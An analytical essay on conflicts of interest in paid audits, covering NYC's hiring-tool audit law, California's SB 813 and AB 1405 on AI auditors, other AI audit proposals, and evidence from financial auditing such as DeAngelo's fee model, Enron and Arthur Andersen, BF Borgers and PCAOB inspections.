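For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the months after enforcement of New York City's law began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that an employer uses an automated hiring tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

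The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Of two employers using the same tool, one may need an audit only because it gives the tool's score slightly more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

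Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools were fair, because employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and federal law did not protect an employer that published one to comply with a city law. We also can't tell from these figures whether the auditors were lenient.

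*Auditing Work* (2024) is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The study also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

According to the study, the law requires only a report, so an auditor that wants to reduce discrimination has to offer other services, such as advice on redesigning the tool. That advice may be more useful to applicants than the report. But if it also pays better than the audit, the auditor has a reason to treat the audit as a way to win consulting work.

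### The comptroller's check

Both 2024 studies describe the law's first months, so more employers might have complied later. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to make them comply. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

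The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

That second review was a back-check of the city's reviewers, not of the auditors. It counted possible breaches of the law, so it doesn't measure how accurate the auditors' calculations were. The department's poor result is less surprising because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, expects stricter enforcement.

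### What weak enforcement does to the price

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That sounds like enough to make employers buy audits, but an employer will also consider how likely it is to be caught and what publication might cost it. If nobody but the city cares whether it has an audit, the most it should pay is roughly:

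maximum fee = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty − expected legal cost of publishing

A hospital that uses a covered tool to screen nurses might expect a $100,000 penalty if the city catches it without an audit, and put the chance of that at 2%. Avoiding that risk is worth $2,000. If publishing the results would add $5,000 to its expected legal costs, the hospital would be $3,000 worse off even if the audit were free. If better enforcement raised the chance to 20%, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $15,000 for an audit.

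However, the hospital may have another option, which is to give the tool's score the same weight as an interview so that the law no longer applies. If the legal advice and less convenient hiring would cost it $8,000 in total, it would pay an auditor at most $3,000, because publishing would cost another $5,000. Enforcement alone can't raise the fee above that level while the exemption is so easy to use.

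At such prices an auditor can't afford to do much beyond the required arithmetic. Investigating how a vendor had collected its data would cost more, and most employers would have no reason to pay for it, because a basic report satisfies the law equally well. Employers who did pay more for one auditor than another would probably do so for a reputation that might impress a court, or for a better-looking ratio.

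### California's SB 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or remove them.

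SB 813 changed a great deal, so it matters which version a source describes. GovBuddy's legislative tracker page, *SB 813* (2026), includes the full final text, but the summary at the top describes an earlier draft with a state AI commission that would have charged fees to cover its costs. The legislature removed the commission in late August.

The final law allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". The IVO must not accept terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. It must also not let its financial relationships affect its judgement, or depend on the company for its operations or management.

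The ban on result-contingent fees is clear but narrow. It is one of the criteria the agency must consider when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, and it does not apply to an AI auditor that never seeks that designation. The law attaches no fine to the ban, so an IVO that broke it would mainly risk losing its designation.

### Testing the fee rule

If Harrow became an IVO, it could no longer legally charge Bellwick extra for passing an assessment, as Fairly Trained in effect does. It also could not legally charge a fee for each flaw it found.

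But Bellwick can still decide whether to hire Harrow again. Suppose Harrow charges a flat $240,000 and would lose $80,000 of yearly profit if Bellwick left. Bellwick is 90% likely to renew after a pass and 40% likely after a fail, so passing Bellwick raises Harrow's expected profit next year by $40,000. Harrow would have to refuse a $40,000 bonus for a pass, but the prospect of renewal gives it the same incentive without appearing in any contract.

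Bellwick also chooses among IVOs, so it can ask other developers which ones are lenient. The law doesn't limit how many it may hire or require it to publish their findings, so it can still keep hiring IVOs until one passes it.

Payments for other services are another gap. Bellwick could pay Harrow the market rate of $240,000 for the assessment, whatever the result, and another $500,000 to train its staff. If Harrow expected to lose the training contract after a bad report, the $500,000 would in practice depend on the result. The agency could close this gap in its detailed criteria, for example by limiting the share of an IVO's income that may come from one client, as accountants' rules do.

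The phrase "reasonable market rates" is presumably meant to stop a company from hiding a bribe in an inflated invoice. To apply it, the agency needs to know the market rate, but the law neither sets a reference price nor requires anyone to publish fees. The agency could collect quotes from several evaluators for ordinary business software, but for frontier models there may be only a handful of comparable jobs a year, under contracts that keep the terms confidential.

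Even with good data, the market rate would be a poor measure of quality. Harrow could defend charging extra for its reputation by showing that its other clients pay the same, even if it finds no more flaws than a cheaper rival. If developers generally paid more for lenient evaluators, that higher price would become the market rate.

A fee can also be suspiciously low. Harrow might assess Bellwick for $20,000, hoping to win the $500,000 training contract. The law permits payment at market rates but does not state that a lower fee is improper, so it is unclear whether it forbids this.

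An IVO must report each year on changes to its funding that bear on its independence, but it doesn't have to list its fees. The agency could ask IVOs to report their fees and hours in confidence, then publish the averages as a benchmark for what counts as "reasonable".

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Customers may ask for an audit, and having one may also help a company if it is sued. If a court is deciding whether an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit was carried out under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

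The bill originally offered a far bigger reward for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes a version that made certification a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company sees serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which evidence could overcome, that the developer had taken due care. The final law includes neither the defence nor the presumption.

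This change lowers the fees evaluators can charge because it makes passing an audit worth less. Suppose Bellwick has a 10% chance each year of facing a $10 million claim, which it would lose half the time. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, and a complete defence would save Bellwick all of it. If passing an audit instead reduced its chance of losing from 50% to 45%, it would save $50,000 a year. Evaluators couldn't charge nearly as much for this weaker protection, but Bellwick would also have much less reason to look for an evaluator that would pass anything.

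The final wording refers to having an audit, not passing one. A patient suing Bellwick might therefore use a bad audit as evidence that the company knew about the leaks. A company that expects to do badly may prefer not to be audited, or may pay for a private trial run first. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give an audit, and they might reasonably give less to one from an evaluator that Bellwick chose and pays every year.

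### AB 1405's register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to more auditors than SB 813. Its final text, as given on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Covered audits are those of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

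Auditors will pay a yearly registration fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. They must tell the agency what standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. These disclosures could provide some information on quality, although the auditors will write them themselves and may redact trade secrets. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

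AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from taking on an audit if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit is not such an interest by itself. Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 does not explicitly ban result-contingent fees. A bonus for a pass would surely count as an impairing interest, but the agency would have to decide that case by case or write its own rule. Auditors also may not assess systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run, so a firm could not advise Bellwick on its safeguards and then audit them.

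The bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as it progressed. Early drafts barred an auditor from accepting a job with the client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Harrow's lead tester could sign a favourable report on Friday and ask Bellwick for a job on Monday. If last autumn's assessment had been a covered audit, the final rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. But it doesn't cover a tester who is only hoping for an offer, and a 12-month wait would have made that prospect less attractive.

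A later draft added a 12-month rule in the other direction, which barred an auditor from assessing a client that had employed it during the previous year. The final version is narrower and only prevents an auditing firm from assigning someone who worked for the client within the past 12 months and had a significant part in the matter under audit. Someone who worked in another of the client's departments can join the audit immediately.

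Licensed accountants and their firms must register but need not follow AB 1405's independence rules if they comply with their profession's. This spares them two similar codes, and the professional rules are stricter in places. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. An accounting firm and another auditor could therefore sell the same AI audit but follow different independence rules and face different investigators.

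There may be few covered audits to sell. A July analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), found that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite many attempts. Legislators had dropped audit requirements from bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots. Business groups had argued that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. California is now trying to establish the profession first, but firms will be slow to train auditors if no law requires the audits.

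### Who wanted these laws

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifiers. According to the Senate committee's analysis, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. The version of the bill the committee analysed would have required the state to designate at least one certifier, whose certificates would have protected developers from most lawsuits. Fathom may sincerely believe that the scheme would make AI safer, but its estimate of how many others could qualify deserves some caution, because it hoped to sell a very valuable product with few competitors.

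Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* predicts a "race to the top", in which companies compete to earn a trusted seal. But the Senate committee's analysis warned that certifiers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards. To prevent this, Fathom proposes that the state set the goals and revoke the licence of any IVO that loses its independence. That could work if the state checked the IVOs' findings, but the final law doesn't require it to repeat any of their assessments.

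The final law refers to an IVO's independence from the company it assesses, whereas the early bill would have made the state consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry as a whole. Fathom describes IVOs as "fully independent from industry", but an IVO that earned all its income from AI companies could qualify under the final law. An IVO in which a rival of the assessed company had invested might also qualify, if it managed the conflict of interest. Amendments agreed in April 2025 would also have required rules on disclosing certification revenue, but the final law does not include this requirement.

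Eticas, which sells audits, also supported the bill. So did organisations with no obvious product to sell, including Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August changes. Its letter to the bill's author, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks. It also objected that applicants need not have a minimum amount of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This objection is strong because a state designation will impress customers whether or not the evaluator is competent. However, the agency could still add such requirements.

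The alliance warned in its letter that the courtroom provision might push companies into buying audits defensively, and it asked the legislature to specify that not having an audit is not evidence of negligence. The legislature did not do so. The alliance would rather have companies assess their own risks. That would cost its members less, and no outside evaluator would depend on them for fees because there would be no outside evaluator.

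A developer can belong to the alliance and still support audits. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's bill to make them compulsory. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic called for compulsory independent evaluation, paid for by government or from pooled funds so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. This goes further than SB 813, which would let the assessed company pay.

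### Illinois, Washington and elsewhere

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) discusses California's law alongside the Illinois law, which gives auditors of large frontier developers access to all the material they reasonably need. The auditors' reports must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to the Assembly committee, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO to check their compliance twice a year. A federal centre would license the IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their results. A developer could still choose the most agreeable licensed IVO, but it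 couldn't keep the report from the government.

TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, complained that a pilot programme in Connecticut and an IVO bill in Ohio could subject developers to several incompatible sets of rules. If states had different lists and developers were free to choose any state's, they could also pick the one with the most lenient IVOs.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser than any of these. Its signatories, some of the largest AI companies, agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, objected in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.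 Schellman sells such assessments and would probably benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the objection is sound.

| Measure | Does a company have to buy an audit? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Main safeguard on money or conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if it uses a covered hiring tool | The employer or the tool's vendor | No significant financial interest in either during the audit |
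| California, SB 813 | No | The company under assessment | IVO fees at market rates and never dependent on results |
| California, AB 1405 | No | The company under audit | No interest likely to impair independence |
| Illinois | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer | The report discloses conflicts |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | A federal centre sets the rules |
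| White House accord | Signatories have agreed to assessments | The developer | None defined |

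## Financial audit: brand premiums, low first-year fees and long tenure

American public companies have had to buy audits of their accounts since the 1930s. Each company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and several of the new AI laws would have developers do the same. Researchers can see what thousands of these companies paid, who audited them and which accounts later turned out to be wrong, so they can test ideas that are still guesses for AI.

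### What a threat to leave is worth

A new auditor has to learn the client's business, systems and staff, so its first audit costs more to perform than later ones. Changing auditors also costs the client money, because managers have to compare bids and explain the company again. Linda DeAngelo worked out how these costs affect audit fees in *Auditor independence, ‘low balling’, and disclosure regulation* (1981).

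Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014) restate the model in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*. Let *A* be the normal yearly cost of the audit, *K* the auditor's extra cost in the first year, *S* the client's cost of changing auditors, *F*₁ the first year's fee, *F* the fee in every later year, and *r* the discount rate. The auditor's total profit from the client, in today's money, is:

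profit = F₁ − (A + K) + (F − A)/r

The last term is the value of earning *F* − *A* every year from the second year onwards. This yearly surplus is the quasi-rent, which the auditor loses if the client leaves. When equally good firms compete for a new client, they bid the first fee down until the total profit is zero:

F₁ = A + K − (F − A)/r

So the winner starts at a loss, a practice known as low-balling, and earns the money back later. It can do so because a client that left would have to pay a rival's first-year fee plus its own cost of changing. The incumbent can therefore charge up to *F* = *F*₁ + *S*. Putting the two equations together gives:

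F − A = r(K + S)/(1 + r)

The surplus grows with the cost of changing auditors, and it exists even if every auditor is equally good.

Suppose an audit costs $100,000 a year to carry out and an extra $50,000 in the first year, and the incumbent charges $110,000 a year after that. If the client stays for ten more years, the surplus of $10,000 a year is worth about $61,000 at a discount rate of 10%. Competing firms will therefore bid about $89,000 for a first audit that costs them $150,000.

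Once the first audit is over, the client's threat to leave puts that $61,000 at risk. *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?* (Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan, 2019) points out that the first-year loss is already spent, whatever the auditor does next. Regulators have often worried about that loss, expecting auditors to recoup it by being lenient. A ban on low first-year bids would make the first year more profitable for auditors without reducing the later surplus, so the client would have just as much power over its auditor.

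### Testing the low first-year fee

Barua and colleagues showed that the first-year discount found in many audit studies probably results from how American companies disclose fees. These companies have to disclose only the fee of the auditor that signs the year's report. If that auditor started in September, its predecessor had already done some of the year's work, so the disclosed fee covers only part of a year. The discount had seemed to be one of the most reliable findings in audit research. Of the 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018 that Barua and colleagues surveyed, 27 had found a significant discount when a company changed auditors.

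Their own sample covered 46,970 company-years from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first-year audits. When they used the disclosed fees in the usual way, they found the familiar first-year discount, but it disappeared when they looked at the new auditor's first full year. When they added the old auditor's fee to the new one's, or adjusted for the new auditor's start date, they found that companies paid more than normal in the year of the change. They also did not find that first-year discounts, where they existed, were associated with worse audits.

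This is a problem for DeAngelo's model, in which the first fee is never higher than later ones. But it doesn't show that auditors cover their costs in the first year. In the example above, a first fee of $120,000 would be higher than the later fee of $110,000 but still $30,000 below cost.

Testing that requires data on the auditor's own costs. *The effect of tenure on auditor realization rates* uses such data from one firm's audits of local governments. The firm recovered a larger share of its costs the longer it kept a client among the 127 cities, counties and school districts it had to compete for, but the share did not rise among the 93 special districts, where it faced no real competition. DeAngelo would have predicted this, although one firm's local-government audits are a narrow basis for a conclusion about auditing in general.

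There is better evidence that clients with few alternatives pay more. Chu and colleagues studied American cities between 2000 and 2011 and counted how many audit firms in each local market were large enough to take on a given client. Fees rose steadily as that number fell.

### Other clients as a bond

An auditor that goes easy on one client may keep $61,000 of future surplus, but it risks losing its other clients if anyone finds out. DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that large firms are more independent because they have more clients to lose. Simunic and Stein summarise this argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), describing the surplus from all the other clients as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if it cheats.

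Suppose that all of an auditor's clients are worth the same, that one will certainly leave if the auditor is strict with it, and that all the others will leave if they learn the auditor was lenient. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below one divided by the number of other clients. That threshold is 0.5% for a firm with 200 other clients and 25% for a firm with four others. An evaluator of frontier AI models is much closer to the second firm because it has only a handful of possible clients.

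The bond is weaker if most of the other clients would stay. If only one in ten would leave, the large firm's threshold rises to 5%, and the small firm would gain from leniency even if exposure were certain. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, explains why some might stay. A scandal hurts an auditor's honest clients because readers start to doubt their accounts too, but changing auditors costs money, so these clients may stay and demand a lower fee.

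Simunic and Stein had more basic objections. DeAngelo's model assumes that auditors become much more efficient as they get to know a client, but nobody had shown this when Simunic and Stein wrote. They also thought DeAngelo had neglected the demand side, meaning why some companies want a stricter auditor than others do.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a legal study of AI auditors and certifiers, lists other ways the bond can fail. Outsiders may never discover a bad audit. One client's fees may outweigh the damage to the auditor's reputation, especially if they include consulting. Some firms, or individuals within them, may find it profitable to be known as accommodating.

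The bond belongs to the firm, but a local office usually makes the decisions. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the five largest accounting firms. No client made up as much as 0.2% of the total sales of all the companies its firm audited, but the average client made up about 8% of the total for its local office. Losing one client could therefore take away much of a partner's local work while barely affecting the firm as a whole.

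Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices were more lenient with their most important clients. From 6,747 companies in 1996, they picked 2,439 that had losses or negative cash flow. Auditors had warned that 224 of these might not survive another year. Managers hate this warning, and auditors who issue it often lose the client. An office's larger clients were more likely to receive the warning and had less freedom to adjust their profits through accounting estimates. They concluded that auditors are stricter with important clients because a failure there would do the most damage.

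This is good evidence against the idea that dependence on a client always makes an auditor lenient, but the study's weak point is how it measured a client's importance. Companies did not yet disclose audit fees, so the study used the logarithm of each client's sales. On that scale, a company with $10 billion in sales counts for at most about twice as much as one with $100 million, so the measure mostly reflects how many clients an office has. It is poorly suited to detecting what happens when one client is much larger than the rest.

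### What a famous name costs

Several studies have found that large accounting firms charge more for comparable work. The best known is *Auditor brand name reputations and industry specializations* (Craswell, Francis and Taylor, 1995), which covered 1,484 listed Australian companies when eight firms dominated the market. Those eight charged about 30% more than smaller firms. Among the eight, firms that specialised in the client's industry charged 34% more than those that did not.

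The evidence for brand premiums was always mixed. Simunic and Stein describe a study of 397 American audits in which large firms charged about the same as other firms or slightly less. In a study of 136 Australian companies, large firms charged more, but later work suggested this was mainly true for very small clients. After mergers reduced the number of large firms, *Brand Name Audit Pricing, Industry Specialization, and Leadership Premiums* found little sign of the specialist premium and advised caution about generalising from the 1995 result.

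Brand premiums are hard to measure partly because a fee depends on both the hourly rate and the hours worked. If a large firm charges 30% more and works 30% more hours, it isn't charging a premium. Large firms also tend to have large clients, so a small error in adjusting for client size can look like a premium.

Even a real premium may not reflect reputation or quality. Chu and colleagues suggest that the leading firm in a city charges more because its clients have no alternative. Their model reproduces the premium while assuming that all auditors do equally good work.

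### Whether the dearer audit is better

Clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) tend to have more reliable accounts, but they are also larger and more established. In 2011 Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang examined how much of the difference in reliability came from the clients themselves. They matched Big Four clients with other auditors' clients whose characteristics suggested they were about as likely to hire a Big Four firm. They then compared the two groups on how far profits depended on unexplained accounting adjustments, how high a return investors demanded, and how accurate analysts' forecasts were. They found no statistically significant difference in any of these three signs of audit quality.

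*Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (DeFond, Erkens and Zhang, 2017) replied that such results depend on which characteristics researchers match on, how close a match they require, and how many matches they allow for each company. DeFond and colleagues tried random combinations of these choices with four measures of audit quality, and most combinations favoured the large firms on most of the measures.

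The second study is more convincing because it doesn't rest on one set of matching choices. Both studies are less reliable for the biggest companies, because nearly all of them use a Big Four firm and so have no good match. The measures of quality are also all indirect. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both find a problem and report it, which nobody can observe for a particular audit. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng therefore checked the usual measures, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, against what regulators and shareholders had alleged about specific failed audits.

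Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018) tested the link between price and quality more directly in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* They split each unusually high fee into the premium that the auditor generally charges over others for similar clients and the remainder, which was specific to that job. They measured quality mainly by whether the company later had to restate its accounts to correct a serious error.

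An increase of one standard deviation in an auditor's general price level was associated with a 16% to 26% lower chance that a client would restate its accounts. If 4% of companies would otherwise restate, that reduction would bring the rate down to about 3% to 3.4%. A client that paid more than its auditor's other clients was no less likely to restate, and in some tests it was more likely to. It may have paid more because its books were disorganized or because it bargained badly.

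Audit fees follow quality to some extent, but mostly among small auditors, where the more expensive ones did better work. Among the Big Four, higher fees brought no detectable improvement. The link has also weakened over time, as auditors became more similar in quality but still differed in price. Most of the extra that clients now pay for a leading name is therefore probably a reputation premium. Clients may have noticed, since in recent years they have become more likely to dismiss expensive auditors.

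### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, tax work and other services, which companies reported as a single figure. At a meeting in February 2001 about whether to keep Enron as a client, Andersen's partners discussed the possibility that fees from Enron would reach $100 million a year.

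The $52 million from Enron was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen had too much to lose elsewhere to risk being lenient. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston office and to the partners whose careers depended on it. Losing Enron would have hurt mainly them, while a scandal would hurt the whole firm.

Andersen also had some reason to think it could survive a scandal. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and most of its other clients stayed.

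After Enron collapsed, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and clients left in large numbers. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's audit business was gone. Andersen did have the bond that DeAngelo described, and lost all of it, but the prospect of losing it had not protected Enron's shareholders. We can't tell how many clients would have left over the bad audits if there had been no criminal charge.

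### Does consulting income change opinions?

Before Enron's collapse, the SEC tried to stop auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the SEC failed mainly because it lacked evidence that consulting compromised audits, and it settled for making companies disclose what they paid for each service. Francis sent the SEC his study as evidence on this point. He conceded that the study was not about consulting but argued that if large audit fees do not make auditors lenient, there is less reason to worry about consulting fees. He held a professorship named after KPMG, which sold consulting, though that is no reason to dismiss the result.

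In July 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, financial system design and internal auditing. But most academic studies of the new fee data did not find that auditors with more consulting income gave more favourable opinions. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that the design of these studies made them likely to miss an effect, and report stronger evidence of a problem.

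The disagreement may partly reflect what researchers can measure. A test of average behaviour across thousands of companies could easily miss a few dozen very large clients whose auditors ignore problems, and those few cases could do most of the damage. The case for a ban therefore depends more on rare disasters than on the average audit.

A ban makes advice more expensive, because an auditor that already knows a company can advise it for less. Simunic found signs of this in American fee data from before the ban. But in the same data, 62% of companies had bought no consulting from their auditors over three years, so most would have lost little. The EU bans only some services and limits fees for the rest to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Under such a limit, assuming steady audit fees, Andersen could have earned at most about $17.5 million from non-audit work for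 Enron, compared with the $27 million it received.

### BF Borgers and the cheap end of the market

In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a small accounting firm in Colorado, of faking audit work. According to the SEC, more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on work that did not meet professional standards. Staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. The SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies.

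BF Borgers had more than 350 clients and did not depend on any of them. It would have met a limit on income from any one client, and by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have been fairly safe. The problem was how much it could save by not doing proper audits. Many small listed companies need an auditor's signature only because the law requires one, and they look for a cheap one. Suppose a firm charges such a client $60,000, and a proper audit would cost $55,000. If the firm copies last year's papers for $10,000 instead, its profit rises from $5,000 to $50,000, and it can do this with every client at once. No client has to pressure the firm or even know what it is doing.

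The clients all had to find new auditors quickly, including those with honest accounts, which is the harm to other clients that Arruñada described.

### Changing the partner or the firm

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. This can break up a friendship between the partner and the client's managers, and it gives a second partner the chance to find the first one's mistakes. But the firm keeps the client, so it still has future surplus to lose if the client leaves.

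Forcing the company to change audit firms reduces that risk. In the earlier example, an auditor stands to lose $61,000 by being strict when it has ten more years left, about $38,000 when it has five, and nothing in its final year. But each new firm has to learn the business, which costs $50,000 in the example, and it may miss things while it learns.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that new auditors there charged less than normal at first, despite working more hours, and then raised their fees. The quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years than later. So compulsory rotation seems to produce a few years of weaker audits, along with the low first-year fees that Barua and colleagues did not find in the United States.

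Since 2016, the EU has required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow up to twenty if the company puts the work out to tender. The United States considered such a rule and dropped it. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated what mandatory rotation would cost American companies. They treated the Big Four as different products, so a company loses something when it has to leave the firm it prefers, even if the next one charges the same. The choice of a new firm can be very narrow, because there are only four large firms and some may already be selling the company services that its auditor is not allowed to provide.

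Tendering an audit without a duty to change auditors may work better than mandatory rotation. In the theoretical model in *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), investors learn something from whether a company keeps its auditor after seeing rival bids, but nothing from a change the law forces on every company. The existing auditor can charge extra when the audit is tendered because it knows the client better than its rivals do.

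### Audit committees and income limits

The same law took the choice of auditor away from managers. In a listed American company, a committee of independent directors now has to hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The company still pays the fee, but the managers whose work the auditor checks should no longer be able to fire it.

In practice managers have kept some influence over the choice of auditor. The 30 experienced auditors whom Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010) thought audit committees had become more active and expert, but many reported that management still drove decisions to appoint or dismiss auditors. Nineteen of the twenty committee members interviewed for *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) considered audit quality in the market strong. They were judging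 auditors they had helped to choose, but serious misstatements have indeed been fairly rare since 2007 and seem to be getting rarer.

A firm-wide limit on income from one client would have missed Enron, which supplied less than 1% of Andersen's fees, far below the accountants' 15% threshold. An Australian auditing standard that Reynolds and Francis cite suggested the same 15% limit for each office. An office-level limit applies much closer to the people who feel the pressure, but it would be hard on small offices, some of which had only one listed client.

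### Inspection and its current state in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. Public companies and securities dealers pay for it through a compulsory levy, so neither an auditor nor its client can cut off the board's funding after a bad report. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years. *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation* found that audits improved after inspections began, and more so at the firms inspected annually. Those firms are also the biggest, so inspection frequency may not fully explain the difference.

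Inspectors review the files from a sample of a firm's audits. The most serious result, a Part I.A finding, means the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. These inspections are the closest thing financial audit has to a routine back-check. They also seem to influence auditors' business. Erinc, in a doctoral essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies prefer auditors with better inspection results.

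Accounts can be correct even when inspectors report a finding on the audit. In the 2023 inspections, 26% of the Big Four audits in the sample had a finding, while Doxey and colleagues put the rate of serious misstatements across the market below 5%. An auditor can skip a test and still be right, or do every test and miss a clever fraud. Inspectors also deliberately pick riskier audits, so their sample overstates the rate of findings across all of a firm's clients.

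Inspection results depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors, which has become a pressing problem. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 20% in the 2024 inspections and 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate would have been between 14% and 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. With 64 audits sampled at each firm, these declines are very unlikely to be due to chance.

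The firms may have improved, as they had in the two previous years. But at the same time, the SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several senior posts there (Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026)). Firms can privately challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, and the blog openly speculates that some did so successfully. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but it published nothing similar when it reported the much larger one in August 2026.

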